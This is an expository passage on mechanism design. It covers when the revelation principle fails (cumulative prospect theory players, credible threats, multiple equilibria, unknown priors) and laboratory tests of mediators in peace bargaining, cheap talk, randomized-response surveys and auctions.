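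Phade and Anantharam (2021), in *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents*, give an example with two players, each of one of three types. One type values one outcome enormously, and the designer wants to choose that outcome whenever at least one player has this type. Otherwise, the designer wants to toss a coin to choose between two lotteries, *a* and *b*. The table shows how a player of another type, with moderate preferences, values the available reports. The payoffs are rounded.

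| Report | Chance of 13.6 | Chance of 8.6 | Chance of 5.8 | Chance of 3.8 | Chance of 0 | Value to the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 7/32 | 7/32 | 1/8 | 7/32 | 7/32 | 5.699 |
| Claims the extreme type | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.816 |
| "Moderate, version *a*" | 3/8 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 3/8 | 5.824 |
| "Moderate, version *b*" | 1/16 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/16 | 5.824 |

In the direct mechanism, a moderate player does better by claiming to be the extreme type. The designer could change what happens when both players are moderate, but this would raise the value of honesty to at most 5.799, still less than the value of lying.

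The designer can solve the problem by letting moderate players send either of two messages, one favoring lottery *a* and the other lottery *b*. Each moderate player tosses a coin to decide which to send. The overall chances are the same as in the first row of the table, because that row is the average of the last two. But a player who knows how the coin fell faces one of the lotteries in the last two rows, and prefers it to lying.

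The mediator can restore honesty by tossing the coins itself and privately telling each player the result before asking for types. Players then report their types truthfully, whichever message they received. Phade and Anantharam prove a version of the revelation principle for such mechanisms, although the designer still has to find the right messages.

For such players, it isn't enough either that honesty is best against every possible report by the others. In another of the paper's examples, honesty is worth 2 to a player whichever of two reports the opponent sends, while a lie is worth 1.99 for certain. But a player who considers the two reports equally likely values honesty at only 1.985, and so lies. The designer has to check honesty against every belief a player might hold about the others' reports.

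### Threats in games with several periods

Sugaya and Wolitzky use a three-period game to show how the revelation principle can fail when threats must be credible, meaning that players would be willing to carry them out.

1. In period 1, player 1 chooses A, B or C.
2. In period 2, player 1 sees a signal, which is *n* or *p* with equal probability, and reports to the mediator. The mediator then chooses A or B.
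3. In period 3, player 2 and the mediator learn whether the mediator's choice differed from player 1's. Player 2 then decides whether to punish player 1.

Player 1 gains 1 if the choices differ, loses 1 if punished and loses 3 for choosing C. Player 2 loses 1 by punishing, unless player 1 saw *p* and chose C, in which case player 2 loses nothing by punishing.

The designer wants player 1 and the mediator to choose A together half the time and B together the other half, without any punishment. The mediator recommends A or B with equal probability and makes the same choice. Player 1 gets 0 by obeying and could get 1 by choosing the other letter, so player 2 must threaten to punish whenever the choices differ. The punishment reduces the payoff from switching to 1 − 1 = 0, so player 1 has no reason to disobey.

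This is a Nash equilibrium, because the players follow the plan and nobody triggers the threatened punishment. A sequential equilibrium also requires players to act in their own interest after events that should never happen, and to be able to explain those events by mistakes whose probability shrinks towards zero. When the choices differ, player 2 is willing to punish only if certain that player 1 chose C and saw *p*.

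With honest direct communication, player 2 can never be certain of this. The mediator can't recommend C, even by mistake, because player 1 would disobey. Choosing C takes 3 from player 1's payoff and can add at most 1. Player 1 can therefore choose C only by mistake, after the mediator has recommended A or B.

After that mistake, player 1 wants to avoid punishment and will report whatever makes it least likely. To keep player 1 honest about the signal, the mediator must recommend punishment equally often after *n* and after *p*. But then player 2 learns nothing about the signal from the recommendation, so the probability that player 1 chose C and saw *p* is at most one half. Punishing would lower player 2's payoff by at least 0.5 on average, so player 2 refuses.

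The mediator can't avoid this problem by never recommending punishment after player 1 reports C, because player 1 could then choose A or B at random, falsely report C and gain 0.5 on average.

### How a free pass makes the threat credible

The solution is to give the mediator one more message, a "free pass", in which it promises to ignore whatever player 1 later reports. The mediator sends it only by mistake, with probability 1/*k*, where *k* is large. If player 1 receives it, they choose A or B at random, but choose C by mistake with probability 1/*k*. Since the report will almost certainly have no effect, player 1 has no reason to lie about the choice or the signal.

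The mediator breaks its promise with probability 1/*k*, and then recommends punishment if player 1 has reported C and *p*. This chain of three mistakes has probability of about 1/(2*k*³), with the factor of 1/2 because the signal is *p* half the time. Without a free pass, player 1 makes each possible mistake with probability only 1/*k*⁴.

Suppose that the choices differ and the mediator recommends punishment. Player 2 has two possible explanations. Either player 1 made a mistake after an ordinary recommendation, or player 1 had a free pass, chose C by mistake and honestly reported *p*. The second explanation is much more likely, even though it requires more mistakes. Player 2 is about 97 percent sure that player 1 chose C and saw *p* when *k* is 100, and about 99.7 percent sure when *k* is 1,000. In the limit, as *k* grows, player 2 becomes certain and is willing to punish, so the threat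 is credible. The probability that the mediator ever sends a free pass also shrinks to zero.

In this game, the mediator could use the recommendation "play C" as a code for the free pass, since player 1 would never follow it literally. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend the example so that the mediator must sometimes recommend C literally, so the free pass needs a separate message. They prove that one extra message for each player in each period is always enough.

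The argument depends on players believing that the mediator can make mistakes. If they are sure it can't, as they might be with a reliable program, fewer threats are credible and the paper's main results don't hold.

### When direct mechanisms are still enough

Sugaya and Wolitzky give a simpler rule, based on codominated actions, for finding out what is achievable without working out the mistakes and free passes. An action is codominated if no belief that fits the player's own information could make it worth taking, assuming that the other players will avoid codominated actions in the future. In the example, choosing C is codominated for player 1. For player 2, punishing is codominated when the choices match, because player 1 then can't have chosen C, but not when they differ.

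The designer deletes all codominated actions from the game, then uses the usual linear inequalities to look for honest and obedient Nash equilibria in the remaining game. These equilibria produce exactly the outcomes that some form of communication can support in a sequential equilibrium. The plan in the example passes this test because it calls for punishment only when the choices differ.

In several classes of games, honest direct communication is enough to support every outcome that any form of communication can support in a sequential equilibrium:

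- games with only one player besides the mediator;
- games in which players only report their types and the mediator makes all the decisions, as in most auctions;
- games in which players choose actions but have no private information that affects payoffs, and each player's payoffs simply add up from period to period;
- social learning games, in which each player acts once and cares only about their own action and the state of the world.

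The same is true of any plan under which no player can be sure, from what they observe, that another has deviated. The free pass therefore matters mainly in games where several players have private information and act over several periods.

### Assumptions to check

| Assumption | How it can fail | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Every type can send every report | The mediator sends a message for a liar that the liar couldn't have sent | Check the nested range condition; if it fails, ask for the type in words and then for specific evidence |
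| Reports cost nothing to send | A rule that makes some types pay for a disguise can keep out others | Treat the disguise as an action that the mediator recommends |
| Reports cost nothing to compute | Players make up details that don't affect the outcome | Ask only for what the rule uses |
| The mediator can commit | The mediator uses honest reports against the players | Limit what the mediator learns, and require its later choices to be optimal |
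| There is only one designer | Players also know about other designers' rules | Ask for extended types |
| Players maximize expected payoffs | Mixing two acceptable lotteries makes lying attractive | Send players private messages before asking for types |
| Threats don't have to be credible | A player refuses to carry out a punishment | Exclude codominated actions, and allow one extra message if necessary |

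## Ruling out equilibria in which players lie

Incentive compatibility makes honesty an equilibrium, but not necessarily the only one. The condition doesn't cover what players want to do if the others lie, as Palfrey and Srivastava point out in *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information* (1989). Many mechanisms, including the peace plan, therefore have several equilibria, and players may settle on one the designer didn't want.

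### Two agents who lie together

Whitmeyer gives an example with two agents, each of type 0 or type 1 with equal probability. Each agent reports 0 or 1, and the mediator picks the outcome that corresponds to the pair of reports. Both agents get 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. Each agent therefore does best by lying if it expects the other to lie and telling the truth otherwise, so joint lying is an equilibrium, as is joint honesty.

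The designer does best if the agents settle on honesty. Suppose she gets 10 if both are honest, 6 if both lie and 4 if only one lies. There are also equilibria in which each agent lies half the time, and these give her ¼ × 10 + ¼ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 6 on average.

She can make sure of this by letting each agent send a third message, C, which doesn't correspond to any type. The table shows an agent's payoffs in the new mechanism.

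| Agent's own message | Other tells the truth | Other lies | Other sends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A lie | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −½ | 1 | −½ |

Sending C is better than lying whatever the other agent does, so neither agent lies. Once lies are ruled out, telling the truth is better than sending C, so in the only equilibrium both agents always tell the truth.

No direct mechanism can achieve this. To get 10 in every case, the designer needs a different outcome for each of the four pairs of types. Each agent in a direct mechanism has only two possible reports, so there are only four pairs of reports, and each must lead to a different one of these outcomes. The mechanism must then be the original one, perhaps with the labels 0 and 1 swapped, and joint lying is an equilibrium again. Direct mechanisms whose best equilibrium gives the designer almost 10 also have an equilibrium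 that gives her about 6.

### Why the revelation principle needs optimism

How much this matters depends on how the designer judges a mechanism with several equilibria. If she counts only the best one, the direct mechanism is worth 10 and the third message adds nothing. If she counts only the worst, the direct mechanism is worth 6. Even if she weights the best equilibrium at 99 percent and the worst at 1 percent, the direct mechanism is worth 9.96, so she prefers the mechanism with the third message.

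Whitmeyer's theorem generalizes this. It covers every rule that assigns each mechanism a value between its worst and best equilibrium payoffs, provided the value varies continuously with those payoffs. Among these rules, the revelation principle holds in every environment if and only if the designer judges each mechanism by its best equilibrium.

The "if" part is the classical theorem. To prove the "only if" part, Whitmeyer takes any other way of judging and finds a list of payoffs that is valued below its best payoff. He then builds a game whose direct mechanism has exactly those equilibrium payoffs. The types are arranged in a circle, and each agent wants to misreport by the same number of steps as the other. With five types, both agents may tell the truth, both may report the next type along, and so on, so there are five equilibria, each with a different payoff for the designer. Giving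 each agent one extra message again leaves only the honest equilibrium. The theorem still holds if types are independent and each agent cares only about the outcome and their own type.

In *What it is to Obey*, Whitmeyer (2026) proves the same result for a mediator who recommends actions to players with incomplete information. In the example, each of two agents has a target action. One agent, chosen at random, is the leader and wants to take their target action whatever the other does. The other is the follower and wants to take theirs exactly when the leader does. If the mediator only recommends the target actions, neither agent knows their role. Their payoffs, averaged over the two roles, are the 0 and −1 of the reporting game, so it is an equilibrium for both to disobey. If the mediator also tells them their roles, the leader takes the target action and the follower does too.

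When the players have no private information and know everything that affects payoffs, a designer who judges by the worst equilibrium can also restrict herself to recommending actions. Players can always ignore the mediator and play the worst equilibrium of the original game, so she cannot guarantee herself more than her payoff in that equilibrium, whatever messages she uses. She can guarantee that payoff by recommending that equilibrium.

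### When honesty is a dominant strategy

Bad equilibria can exist even under the strictest standard of honesty, which requires honesty to be a dominant strategy. *Implementation in Dominant Strategies under Complete and Incomplete Information* (Repullo, 1985) gives an example with two agents, each of type 0 or 1 with equal probability. The designer wants a different outcome for each pair of types. An agent of type 0 gets 2 if the other reports 0 and 4 if the other reports 1, whatever the agent's own report. An honest agent of type 1 gets the same amounts and can never gain by lying. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both agents.

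An agent of type 0 loses nothing by reporting 1, and the other agent gains. If both agents always report 1, the designer gets the same outcome for every pair of types, and each agent gets 4 for certain, compared with an average of 3 when both are honest.

Designers often answer that they can announce the equilibrium they want along with the rules, a defense that *Mechanism Design for Fair Allocation* (2015) calls "focusing". An announcement may be enough when players are equally happy with either equilibrium, but in Repullo's example both agents have a good reason to ignore it. Repullo concludes that a designer should require every equilibrium to produce an acceptable outcome, which economists call full implementation.

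### Letting someone object

A designer can sometimes achieve full implementation by letting players object to the rule that turns reports into outcomes and propose a different one. A useful objection benefits the player who makes it only if others are lying.

*Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* gives an example. A senior and a junior analyst each privately see a sign of high or low demand, and their signs agree two thirds of the time. The board wants to invest if both signs are high, exit if the senior analyst's is low, and otherwise change nothing. It pays each analyst 1 if their reports agree and nothing if they don't. Honesty is an equilibrium, but there are also equilibria in which both analysts always report "high", both always report "low", or both always report the opposite of what they saw.

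If both analysts always report "high", the firm always invests. The firm's compliance officer gets −1 from investing, 0 from exiting and 2 from no change. The officer can object by proposing a different rule, under which the firm changes nothing after two "high" reports and invests after any other pair. This raises the officer's payoff from −1 to 2 if the analysts always report "high". If they are honest, the officer averages 0 under either rule and has no reason to object. A similar objection rules out "always low".

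Nobody can usefully object when both analysts report the opposite of what they saw, because each pair of reports is then as common as under honesty. The board can solve this by giving the chief executive a hint about what the junior analyst saw. Suppose the hint is right 75 percent of the time and points to high demand. The executive, who likes investing best, can propose swapping the firm's responses to two "high" and two "low" reports. This lowers the executive's average payoff by 2 if the analysts are honest and raises it by 2 if they are lying. A hint that points to low demand allows a similar objection. Information about other players generally makes honesty harder to sustain, but here it goes to the executive, who has nothing to report.

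The condition behind these objections is called Bayesian monotonicity. For every pattern of lies that would change the outcome, there must be a player with an objection that some type of that player would gain from if the others were telling those lies, but that no type would gain from if everyone were honest. Jackson (1991), in *Bayesian Implementation*, proves that with at least three players, in settings where some players always want a different outcome, a designer can fully implement a rule if and only if it satisfies this condition and incentive compatibility. (A set of several acceptable rules must also satisfy a condition called closure.)

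### A majority vote that no extra message can repair

Many sensible rules fail Bayesian monotonicity. In an example from Palfrey and Srivastava, three people vote between *a* and *b*, and each independently prefers *b* with probability, say, 0.8. Voting honestly is a dominant strategy. But everyone voting for *b* regardless of preference is also an equilibrium, because no single vote can then change the result.

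A player who prefers *a* would have to break the bad equilibrium with an objection that produces *a* when the other two report *b*. When the other two are honest, they both report *b* with probability 0.64, so the objection would produce *a* at least 64 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for an honest vote. Players who prefer *a* would therefore object even when everyone else was honest, and the honest equilibrium would disappear along with the bad one.

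Palfrey and Srivastava solve this by assuming that nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Voting for *b* when you prefer *a* is such a strategy. They prove that under mild conditions a designer can then make any incentive-compatible rule the only equilibrium outcome, provided there are at least three players and each cares only about the outcome and their own type. The mechanism is complicated, with each player submitting a type, a second report about their own or someone else's type, a number for breaking ties and a requested outcome.

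The assumption doesn't help if the voters all want whichever option suits the majority of types. Voting against one's own type may then be sensible, and every mechanism that has the good equilibrium also has the bad one. But Serrano and Vohra (2002), in *A Characterization of Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, study rules that produce the desired outcomes with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. In this voting example and in most settings with at least three alternatives, incentive compatibility is then the only condition needed, as long as players don't choose their messages at random.

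A slight preference for honesty can also help. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, show that simple mechanisms can then fully implement any rule if the designer can suitably punish players separately. The players must know one another's information, or at least the others together must know whatever any one player knows.

### Bets that leave only the honest equilibrium

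Payments can remove bad equilibria without extra messages or assumptions about how players choose between equilibria. Whitmeyer shows this for agents who care only about the outcome, their own type and money, as they do in a variation on the first example. Each agent is of type 0 with probability 0.9 and of type 1 with probability 0.1. When the other agent reports 0, an agent gets 0 for telling the truth and −1 for lying. When the other reports 1, an agent gets −1 for telling the truth and 0 for lying. It is an equilibrium for both agents to tell the truth, because most reports are then 0, but it is also an equilibrium for both to lie, because most reports are then 1.

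Now suppose the mediator adds a bet between the agents:

| Reports | Payment |
|---|---|
| Both 0 | Agent 2 pays agent 1 the sum of 1 |
| One 0 and one 1 | Agent 1 pays agent 2 the sum of 9 |
| Both 1 | Agent 2 pays agent 1 the sum of 81 |

If agent 2 is honest, the bet pays agent 1 an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 for reporting 0 and 0.1 × 81 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 for reporting 1. The same holds for agent 2 if agent 1 is honest. The bet therefore doesn't change either agent's incentive to report honestly when the other does.

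If both agents lie, however, each reports 1 nine times out of ten. Agent 2 then loses 72 on average by reporting 1 and gains 8 by reporting 0. This difference of 80 far exceeds the 1 at stake in the original game, so agent 2 always reports 0. But agent 1 then wants to report 0 as well, which makes agent 2 want to report 1. The agents stop wanting to change only when each reports 1 about as often as an honest agent would. At those frequencies honesty is strictly best, so with these payments it is the only equilibrium. If the payments were 200 times smaller, joint lying would still be an equilibrium.

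Whitmeyer's general construction pairs reports from different agents and adds a bet of this form for each pair. If the agents have different numbers of types, some of one agent's reports may be left unpaired. The designer then makes that agent's payments much smaller than the others'. As a result, the payments no longer balance, but each agent's payments still average zero when the others are honest.

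The bets only work if honesty is strictly best when others are honest. If it is merely as good as lying, the designer first introduces a small probability of using a different rule, under which honesty is strictly dominant. This slightly lowers her payoff. She can therefore use a direct mechanism with only an honest equilibrium to get as close as she likes to the payoff from any equilibrium of any mechanism that the agents are willing to join. She no longer has to assume that they will choose the equilibrium she prefers.

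The result has demanding assumptions:

- The designer can set payments as large as necessary, and agents care only about their average winnings. As with side bets on correlated values, real players may be unable to pay or unwilling to take the risk.
- Types are independent. Otherwise an agent's type would reveal something about the other's likely report, and a bet that was fair for one type would favor another.
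- Agents have private values, meaning that they don't care about each other's types. In the first example they do, because each wants to lie only if the other lies. Two agents who always lie there still report 0 and 1 equally often, as honest agents would, so no payment based on the reports can break up the joint lie.

### A designer who does not know the prior

The designer also needs to know the prior to set fair odds for the bets. If she knows only that the prior is one of several candidates, while the players know which one is correct, the revelation principle itself can fail.

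In Whitmeyer's example, one agent acts as a dictator. Suppose the head office of a farming company has to choose between a spray that kills beetles and one that kills moths. A supplier knows which pest a farm has but earns a commission only on the beetle spray. The farm's manager doesn't know which pest it has but knows which is more common locally. In some regions 80 percent of infestations are beetles, and in others 80 percent are moths. Head office can't tell the regions apart. Head office and the manager each get 10 if the spray matches the pest and 0 otherwise.

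If head office lets the manager choose, it gets 8 on average in every region. In a direct mechanism, the manager has no type to report, because which pest is common locally is part of the prior. The supplier's report is useless, because it wants to sell the beetle spray whatever the pest. Head office must therefore choose without information. If it buys the beetle spray everywhere, it gets 8 in beetle regions and 2 in moth regions. If it chooses at random, it gets 5 in both. Head office would see no loss only if it assumed it was always in a beetle region.

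In this example, if players report honestly to a direct mechanism under one prior, they also do so under the other. In general, though, a player's reasons for honesty depend on the prior, as in the territorial dispute. The revelation principle holds only if all the candidate priors give each type of a player the same beliefs about the others' types, a condition Whitmeyer calls common interim beliefs. Even when this condition holds, the designer must assume both the best equilibrium and the best prior. When it fails, even a designer who assumes both does worse in some games if restricted to direct mechanisms. If at least two players each have more than one type, the condition holds only if the designer knows the prior exactly.

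The designer can avoid this problem by asking the players for the prior as well as their types. Head office would also ask the manager which pest is common in the region. With these reports, the revelation principle again requires optimism only about which equilibrium the players choose.

A more cautious designer might want every equilibrium to give the right outcome whatever the prior. *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (2019) shows that she then needs a rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy and gives the right outcome in every equilibrium, even when the players know each other's types. Majority voting fails the second condition, because when three people all prefer *a* and know it, all voting for *b* is still an equilibrium.

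## Testing a mediator on people

A designer can check mathematically that players gain nothing by lying, but people may still lie because they misunderstand the rule, expect others to lie or ignore small losses. Economists therefore pay volunteers to play these games in a laboratory. The experimenter assigns each player's type and can count the lies, which is rarely possible outside the laboratory.

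### The peace plan in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested the two peace plans they had calculated, one for disputes in which half of the contestants are strong and one for disputes in which a third are. They held 12 sessions at Columbia University, six for each plan, with 12 participants per session, mostly undergraduates. In every round, the computer paired participants anonymously and at random to dispute 100 points, which shrank to 70 if they fought.

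After ten practice rounds without messages, each session compared three ways of communicating:

- **Direct messages (20 rounds).** The two contestants told each other they were strong or weak, or stayed silent. Each then demanded 30, 50 or 70 points, or walked out. War followed if the demands added up to more than 100 or if either walked out.
- **Computer mediator (20 rounds).** The contestants reported privately to a computer that followed the theoretically best plan, which stayed on a screen in front of everyone. They then accepted or rejected its proposal.
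- **Human mediator (30 rounds).** A third participant received the reports and chose what to propose, without announcing a plan. The mediator earned 60 points if both contestants accepted, 20 if either refused, and 40 for refusing to mediate.

Half of the sessions began with direct messages and half with the computer, so that practice favored neither.

### More honesty but no more peace

| | Direct messages | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Theory for the computer's plan |
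|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Half of contestants strong** | | | | |
| Honest reports by weak contestants | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Disputes that ended in peace | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| **A third of contestants strong** | | | | |
| Honest reports by weak contestants | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Disputes that ended in peace | 49% | 40% | 46% | 77.8% |

As the theory predicts, weak contestants admitted their weakness far more often to a confidential mediator than to their opponents. Strong contestants were mostly honest however they communicated. But peace was no more common with the computer mediator than with direct messages. Direct messages have equilibria in which 59 and 44 percent of disputes end in peace, close to what happened, whereas mediation led to peace less often than the theory predicts.

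The human mediators did worst. When half of the contestants were strong, the plan called for mediators to refuse half of the time after both contestants reported being strong, but human mediators refused only 36 percent of the time. They had no reputation to protect and no announced rule to follow.

When half of the contestants were strong, the extra wars with the computer had two main causes. Weak contestants who claimed to be strong made the computer refuse to mediate more often, and strong contestants who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of the equal splits it proposed. When a third were strong, some strong contestants claimed to be weak and then rejected more than 80 percent of the equal splits they received.

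### How a few lies undo the plan

In the plan for disputes where half of the contestants are strong, a contestant offered an equal split cannot tell whether the opponent is strong or weak. If everyone else is honest and obedient, a strong contestant offered this split expects 50 points whether they accept or fight.

If one weak contestant in ten claims to be strong, a strong contestant who is offered an equal split faces a weak opponent with probability 0.437 instead of 0.429, and war brings 50.3 points on average. A strong contestant who maximizes expected points should therefore reject the split. Lies by strong contestants have a similar effect, because the computer proposes an equal split less often when a strong opponent poses as weak. The proposal is then a stronger sign that the opponent is weak.

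Once strong contestants expect one another to reject equal splits, they have a much stronger reason to reject them. A strong opponent will start a war anyway, so accepting changes the outcome only against a weak opponent. In that case, war brings 70 points instead of 50.

Casella and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever the best plan needs concealment. If players expect any lying, however rare, honest strong contestants don't accept equal splits in any equilibrium of the plan. The chance of peace therefore drops suddenly instead of declining gradually as lies become more common. If nearly everyone is honest but strong contestants reject equal splits, two weak contestants still make peace, but a strong and a weak one do so only when the computer proposes 70 and 30. Under the plan's probabilities, peace then occurs in 56 percent of disputes instead of 87.5 percent.

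Rejecting equal splits is an equilibrium even when everyone is honest. Strong contestants average 52.5 points in both this equilibrium and the peaceful one, but weak contestants average about 34.4, compared with 43.75 in the peaceful one. Strong contestants therefore have no selfish reason to prefer the peaceful equilibrium. The plan has many other equilibria, including some with no peace.

The designer would not have found this problem by checking for trembling-hand perfection, a standard test of whether an equilibrium survives small mistakes. The analyst may choose which mistakes are most likely, and the peaceful equilibrium passes if weak contestants are sufficiently likely to reject proposals by mistake.

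### Cheap mistakes that cause wars

The participants accepted more equal splits than the theory predicts, given how often others lied. Of the 72 who played under this plan, only five always reported honestly and accepted every equal split when strong. Only four always reported honestly and rejected every one. Dislike of risk doesn't seem to explain the acceptances, because the participants who had played most cautiously in the practice rounds accepted equal splits less often. Casella and colleagues think it more likely that the choice made little difference to what participants earned.

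Given how the others actually played, 93 percent of participants lost less than 5 percent of their best possible payoff when strong, and 64 percent did so when weak. If they had chosen at random, only 11 percent would have stayed within that margin when weak. But mistakes that barely reduced a player's payoff could still cause a war.

Under the plan for disputes in which a third of contestants are strong, a strong contestant can lie and cause a war without losing points. A strong contestant who claims to be weak and rejects every proposal gets 70 points against a weak opponent and 35 against a strong one. An honest strong contestant gets the same amounts, but can often receive the 70 peacefully because a weak opponent settles for 30. Casella and colleagues suggest that some participants may have preferred starting a war themselves to letting the computer decide.

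Such ties arise naturally when a designer looks for the best plan. If honesty or acceptance were strictly better for players than the alternative, the designer could usually make war a little rarer before that advantage disappeared. The best plan therefore tends to leave players indifferent, with no allowance for mistakes.

### A plan with room for lies

Casella and colleagues also calculate the best plan without concealment for disputes in which half of the contestants are strong. Two weak contestants always receive an equal split, and a strong and a weak one always receive 70 and 30. When both contestants say they are strong, the computer proposes an equal split with probability 1/5 and otherwise refuses to mediate. In theory this plan keeps the peace in 80 percent of disputes, 7.5 percentage points fewer than the plan with concealment.

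In return, an honest strong contestant has a clear reason to accept an equal split. The computer now proposes one only when the opponent has also reported strength, and if that report is true, war brings 35 points, compared with 50 from the split. By the paper's formula, accepting is at least as good as fighting as long as no more than three quarters of weak contestants lie, provided that strong ones are honest and accept. In the experiment, weak contestants did not admit weakness in 43 percent of their messages to the computer. Strong contestants also have more reason to report honestly, because they average 54 points that way and 52.5 by posing as weak and then fighting.

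Weak contestants are still indifferent between honesty and lying, since both earn them 40 points. The designer can make lying worse for them by proposing an equal split less often when both contestants report strength. If the probability of that proposal is 1/10 instead of 1/5, a lie earns only 37.5 points, but the chance of peace falls from 80 to 77.5 percent.

No participants played under this plan, so its advantage is still theoretical. The plan for disputes in which a third of contestants are strong also concealed nothing, yet it kept the peace in only 46 percent of disputes. Avoiding the sudden drop isn't enough if contestants lose nothing by telling other lies. Giving up concealment may also encourage countries to arm themselves. According to Casella and colleagues, Meirowitz and others found that, of the institutions they studied, only mediation with concealment would not do so.

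### Noise that leaves a margin for honesty

Blume and colleagues designed their own experiment on garbling to allow for mistakes. In the version they describe in a 2019 draft, 456 students in Hong Kong played 60 rounds, half as senders and half as receivers. Only the sender knew which of two equally likely states was true. Each cell gives the sender's points, then the receiver's.

| | Action L | Action C | Action R |
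|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 110, 120 | 10, 0 | 60, 100 |
| State 2 | 80, 0 | 10, 120 | 130, 90 |

A receiver who knows nothing about the state chooses R. Honest direct talk fails because a receiver who knows the state is 2 chooses C, which gives the sender only 10. The sender would rather claim state 1 and get 80.

The mediator always passed on a report of state 2, but it passed on a report of state 1 only half the time and otherwise changed it to "state 2". A receiver who hears "state 2" from the mediator therefore can't rule out state 1, and does best by choosing R. In state 2, the sender earns 130 points by being honest and an average of 105 by lying. In state 1, the sender earns an average of 85 by being honest and 60 by lying.

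If the mediator had passed on 70 percent of the reports of state 1, the sender's expected payoff would have risen from 107.5 to 112.5 and the receiver's from 100 to 102. But a receiver who heard "state 2" would then have been indifferent between R and C, so Blume and colleagues chose the noisier rule.

The table shows what happened in the last ten rounds, with the theory's predictions in brackets.

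| | Direct talk | Mediated talk |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported state 2 honestly | 12% (0%) | 75% (100%) |
| Receivers who chose L after "state 1" | 13% (0%) | 68% (100%) |
| Sender's average points | 80.9 (95) | 85.8 (107.5) |
| Receiver's average points | 85.6 (95) | 90.4 (100) |

Here mediation increased honesty and left both sides better off, though by less than it could have. The margins may have helped, but comparing this game with the peace experiment can't isolate their effect, because this game also has only one informed player and no wars.

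Receivers would have averaged 95 points by ignoring every message and choosing R, but 23 percent of those who heard "state 2" from the mediator chose C. No belief about the sender could justify this choice, because the mediator's noise always left too high a chance that the state was 1. Blume and colleagues think about a fifth of participants may have treated the mediator's messages as if they came directly from the other player.

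In these sessions it made no difference whether messages named a state or recommended an action. But Blume and colleagues report in the published version, *Mediated talk: An experiment* (2023), that mediation fails when the wording doesn't fit the mediator's rule. Several standard criteria for choosing among equilibria predict that mediation would still work in that case. A theory in which people start from a message's literal meaning and reason a few steps from there correctly predicts the failure. A designer therefore has to test a mediator's wording as well as its probabilities.

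Restricting players to a few fixed messages could distort the results. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, compared number messages with free text in direct talk. Senders who could write freely still revealed more than the theory predicts.

### Randomized answers to sensitive questions

In Warner's survey method, a private die roll decides whether respondents answer "yes" or "no" to having a sensitive trait or to lacking it. Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), in *Eliciting private information with noise*, turned this into a laboratory game. They paid participants a bonus for telling the truth. The bonus was too small to make honesty worthwhile under direct questioning, but large enough when the die added noise. Truth-telling increased, even when an honest answer made the respondent look worse. However, the game has many equilibria,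 and the participants' behavior fitted the partly honest ones better than the fully honest ones.

The method also adds noise to the answers, so people can answer honestly more often and still reveal less. In a 2013 draft of the same research, Blume and colleagues reported that randomization made honest answers more frequent but significantly reduced how much the answers revealed.

Even respondents without the sensitive trait may lie. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, ran nine experiments and often got lower estimates from randomized answers than from direct questions. People without the trait feared that a truthful "yes" would look like an admission. Suppose that 20 percent of people have the trait and that respondents roll Warner's die. If everyone is honest, 40 percent answer "yes", which gives the correct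 estimate. But if a quarter of the people without the trait who should answer "yes" answer "no", only a third of all answers are "yes", and the estimated share with the trait falls to zero.

John and colleagues found that the problem disappeared when the behavior was socially desirable, or when the question merely presented it that way. A small change to the method that made respondents less afraid of being misinterpreted also reduced the problem.

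A mediator can instead add the noise itself, after people have answered. Chassang and Zehnder (2019), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, studied this for employees who fear retaliation if they report misconduct. In theory, Warner's method shouldn't help these employees, because they can still give the safe answer. A survey that alters some of the answers should help, because a recorded accusation no longer proves that the employee made one. In the paper's laboratory experiments, altering the answers produced more information than direct questions. Warner's method also did much better than predicted, perhaps because some people follow instructions even when they could gain by ignoring them.

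The AEA RCT Registry (2026) lists a planned laboratory experiment with 172 participants to test whether noisy transmission, using features of blockchains, makes people more truthful.

### When honesty is best whatever others do

When honesty is a dominant strategy, it is each person's best choice even if others lie, but people may not realize this. The system that assigns new doctors to American hospitals asks applicants to rank programs. A computer then applies to each doctor's first choice, moves on to the second if the first rejects them, and so on. Programs keep their best applicants only provisionally until the process ends, so trying for an ambitious first choice doesn't hurt a doctor's chances at the second. Some applicants may still think it does and put a safer program first.

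*Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) describes an experiment by Rees-Jones and Skowronek with medical students who had recently used the real system to make a choice that mattered greatly to their careers. In a paid exercise with the same algorithm, 23 percent of the students submitted a ranking that didn't match their preferences.

In laboratory second-price auctions, participants often bid more than the object is worth to them. They don't learn to stop partly because they lose little by it. Suppose a bidder with a value of 80 faces one rival, whose bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. An honest bid of 80 brings an expected profit of 32, and a bid of 90 brings 31.5. The results differ only when the rival bids between 80 and 90, which happens one time in ten. The higher bid then wins at a loss, but the bidder may still believe that bidding higher helps to win.

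### Simpler rules and better explanations

In 2017 Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard for rules, called obvious strategy-proofness. At any point where a player could lie, the worst outcome from staying honest must be at least as good as the best outcome from lying. Players can then see that honesty is best without working through what others might do.

A sealed second-price auction fails this test. A bidder who values the item at 80 may lose and earn nothing by bidding 80, or may win at a price close to zero by bidding 90. To see that 80 is the better bid, the bidder must compare the two against each possible rival bid. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. At a price of 60, leaving earns nothing, and staying with a plan to leave at 80 can't earn less. Once the price passes 80, staying can only bring a loss. Li found that laboratory participants chose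 the best strategy much more often in the ascending auction, although the two formats give the same result when everyone follows it.

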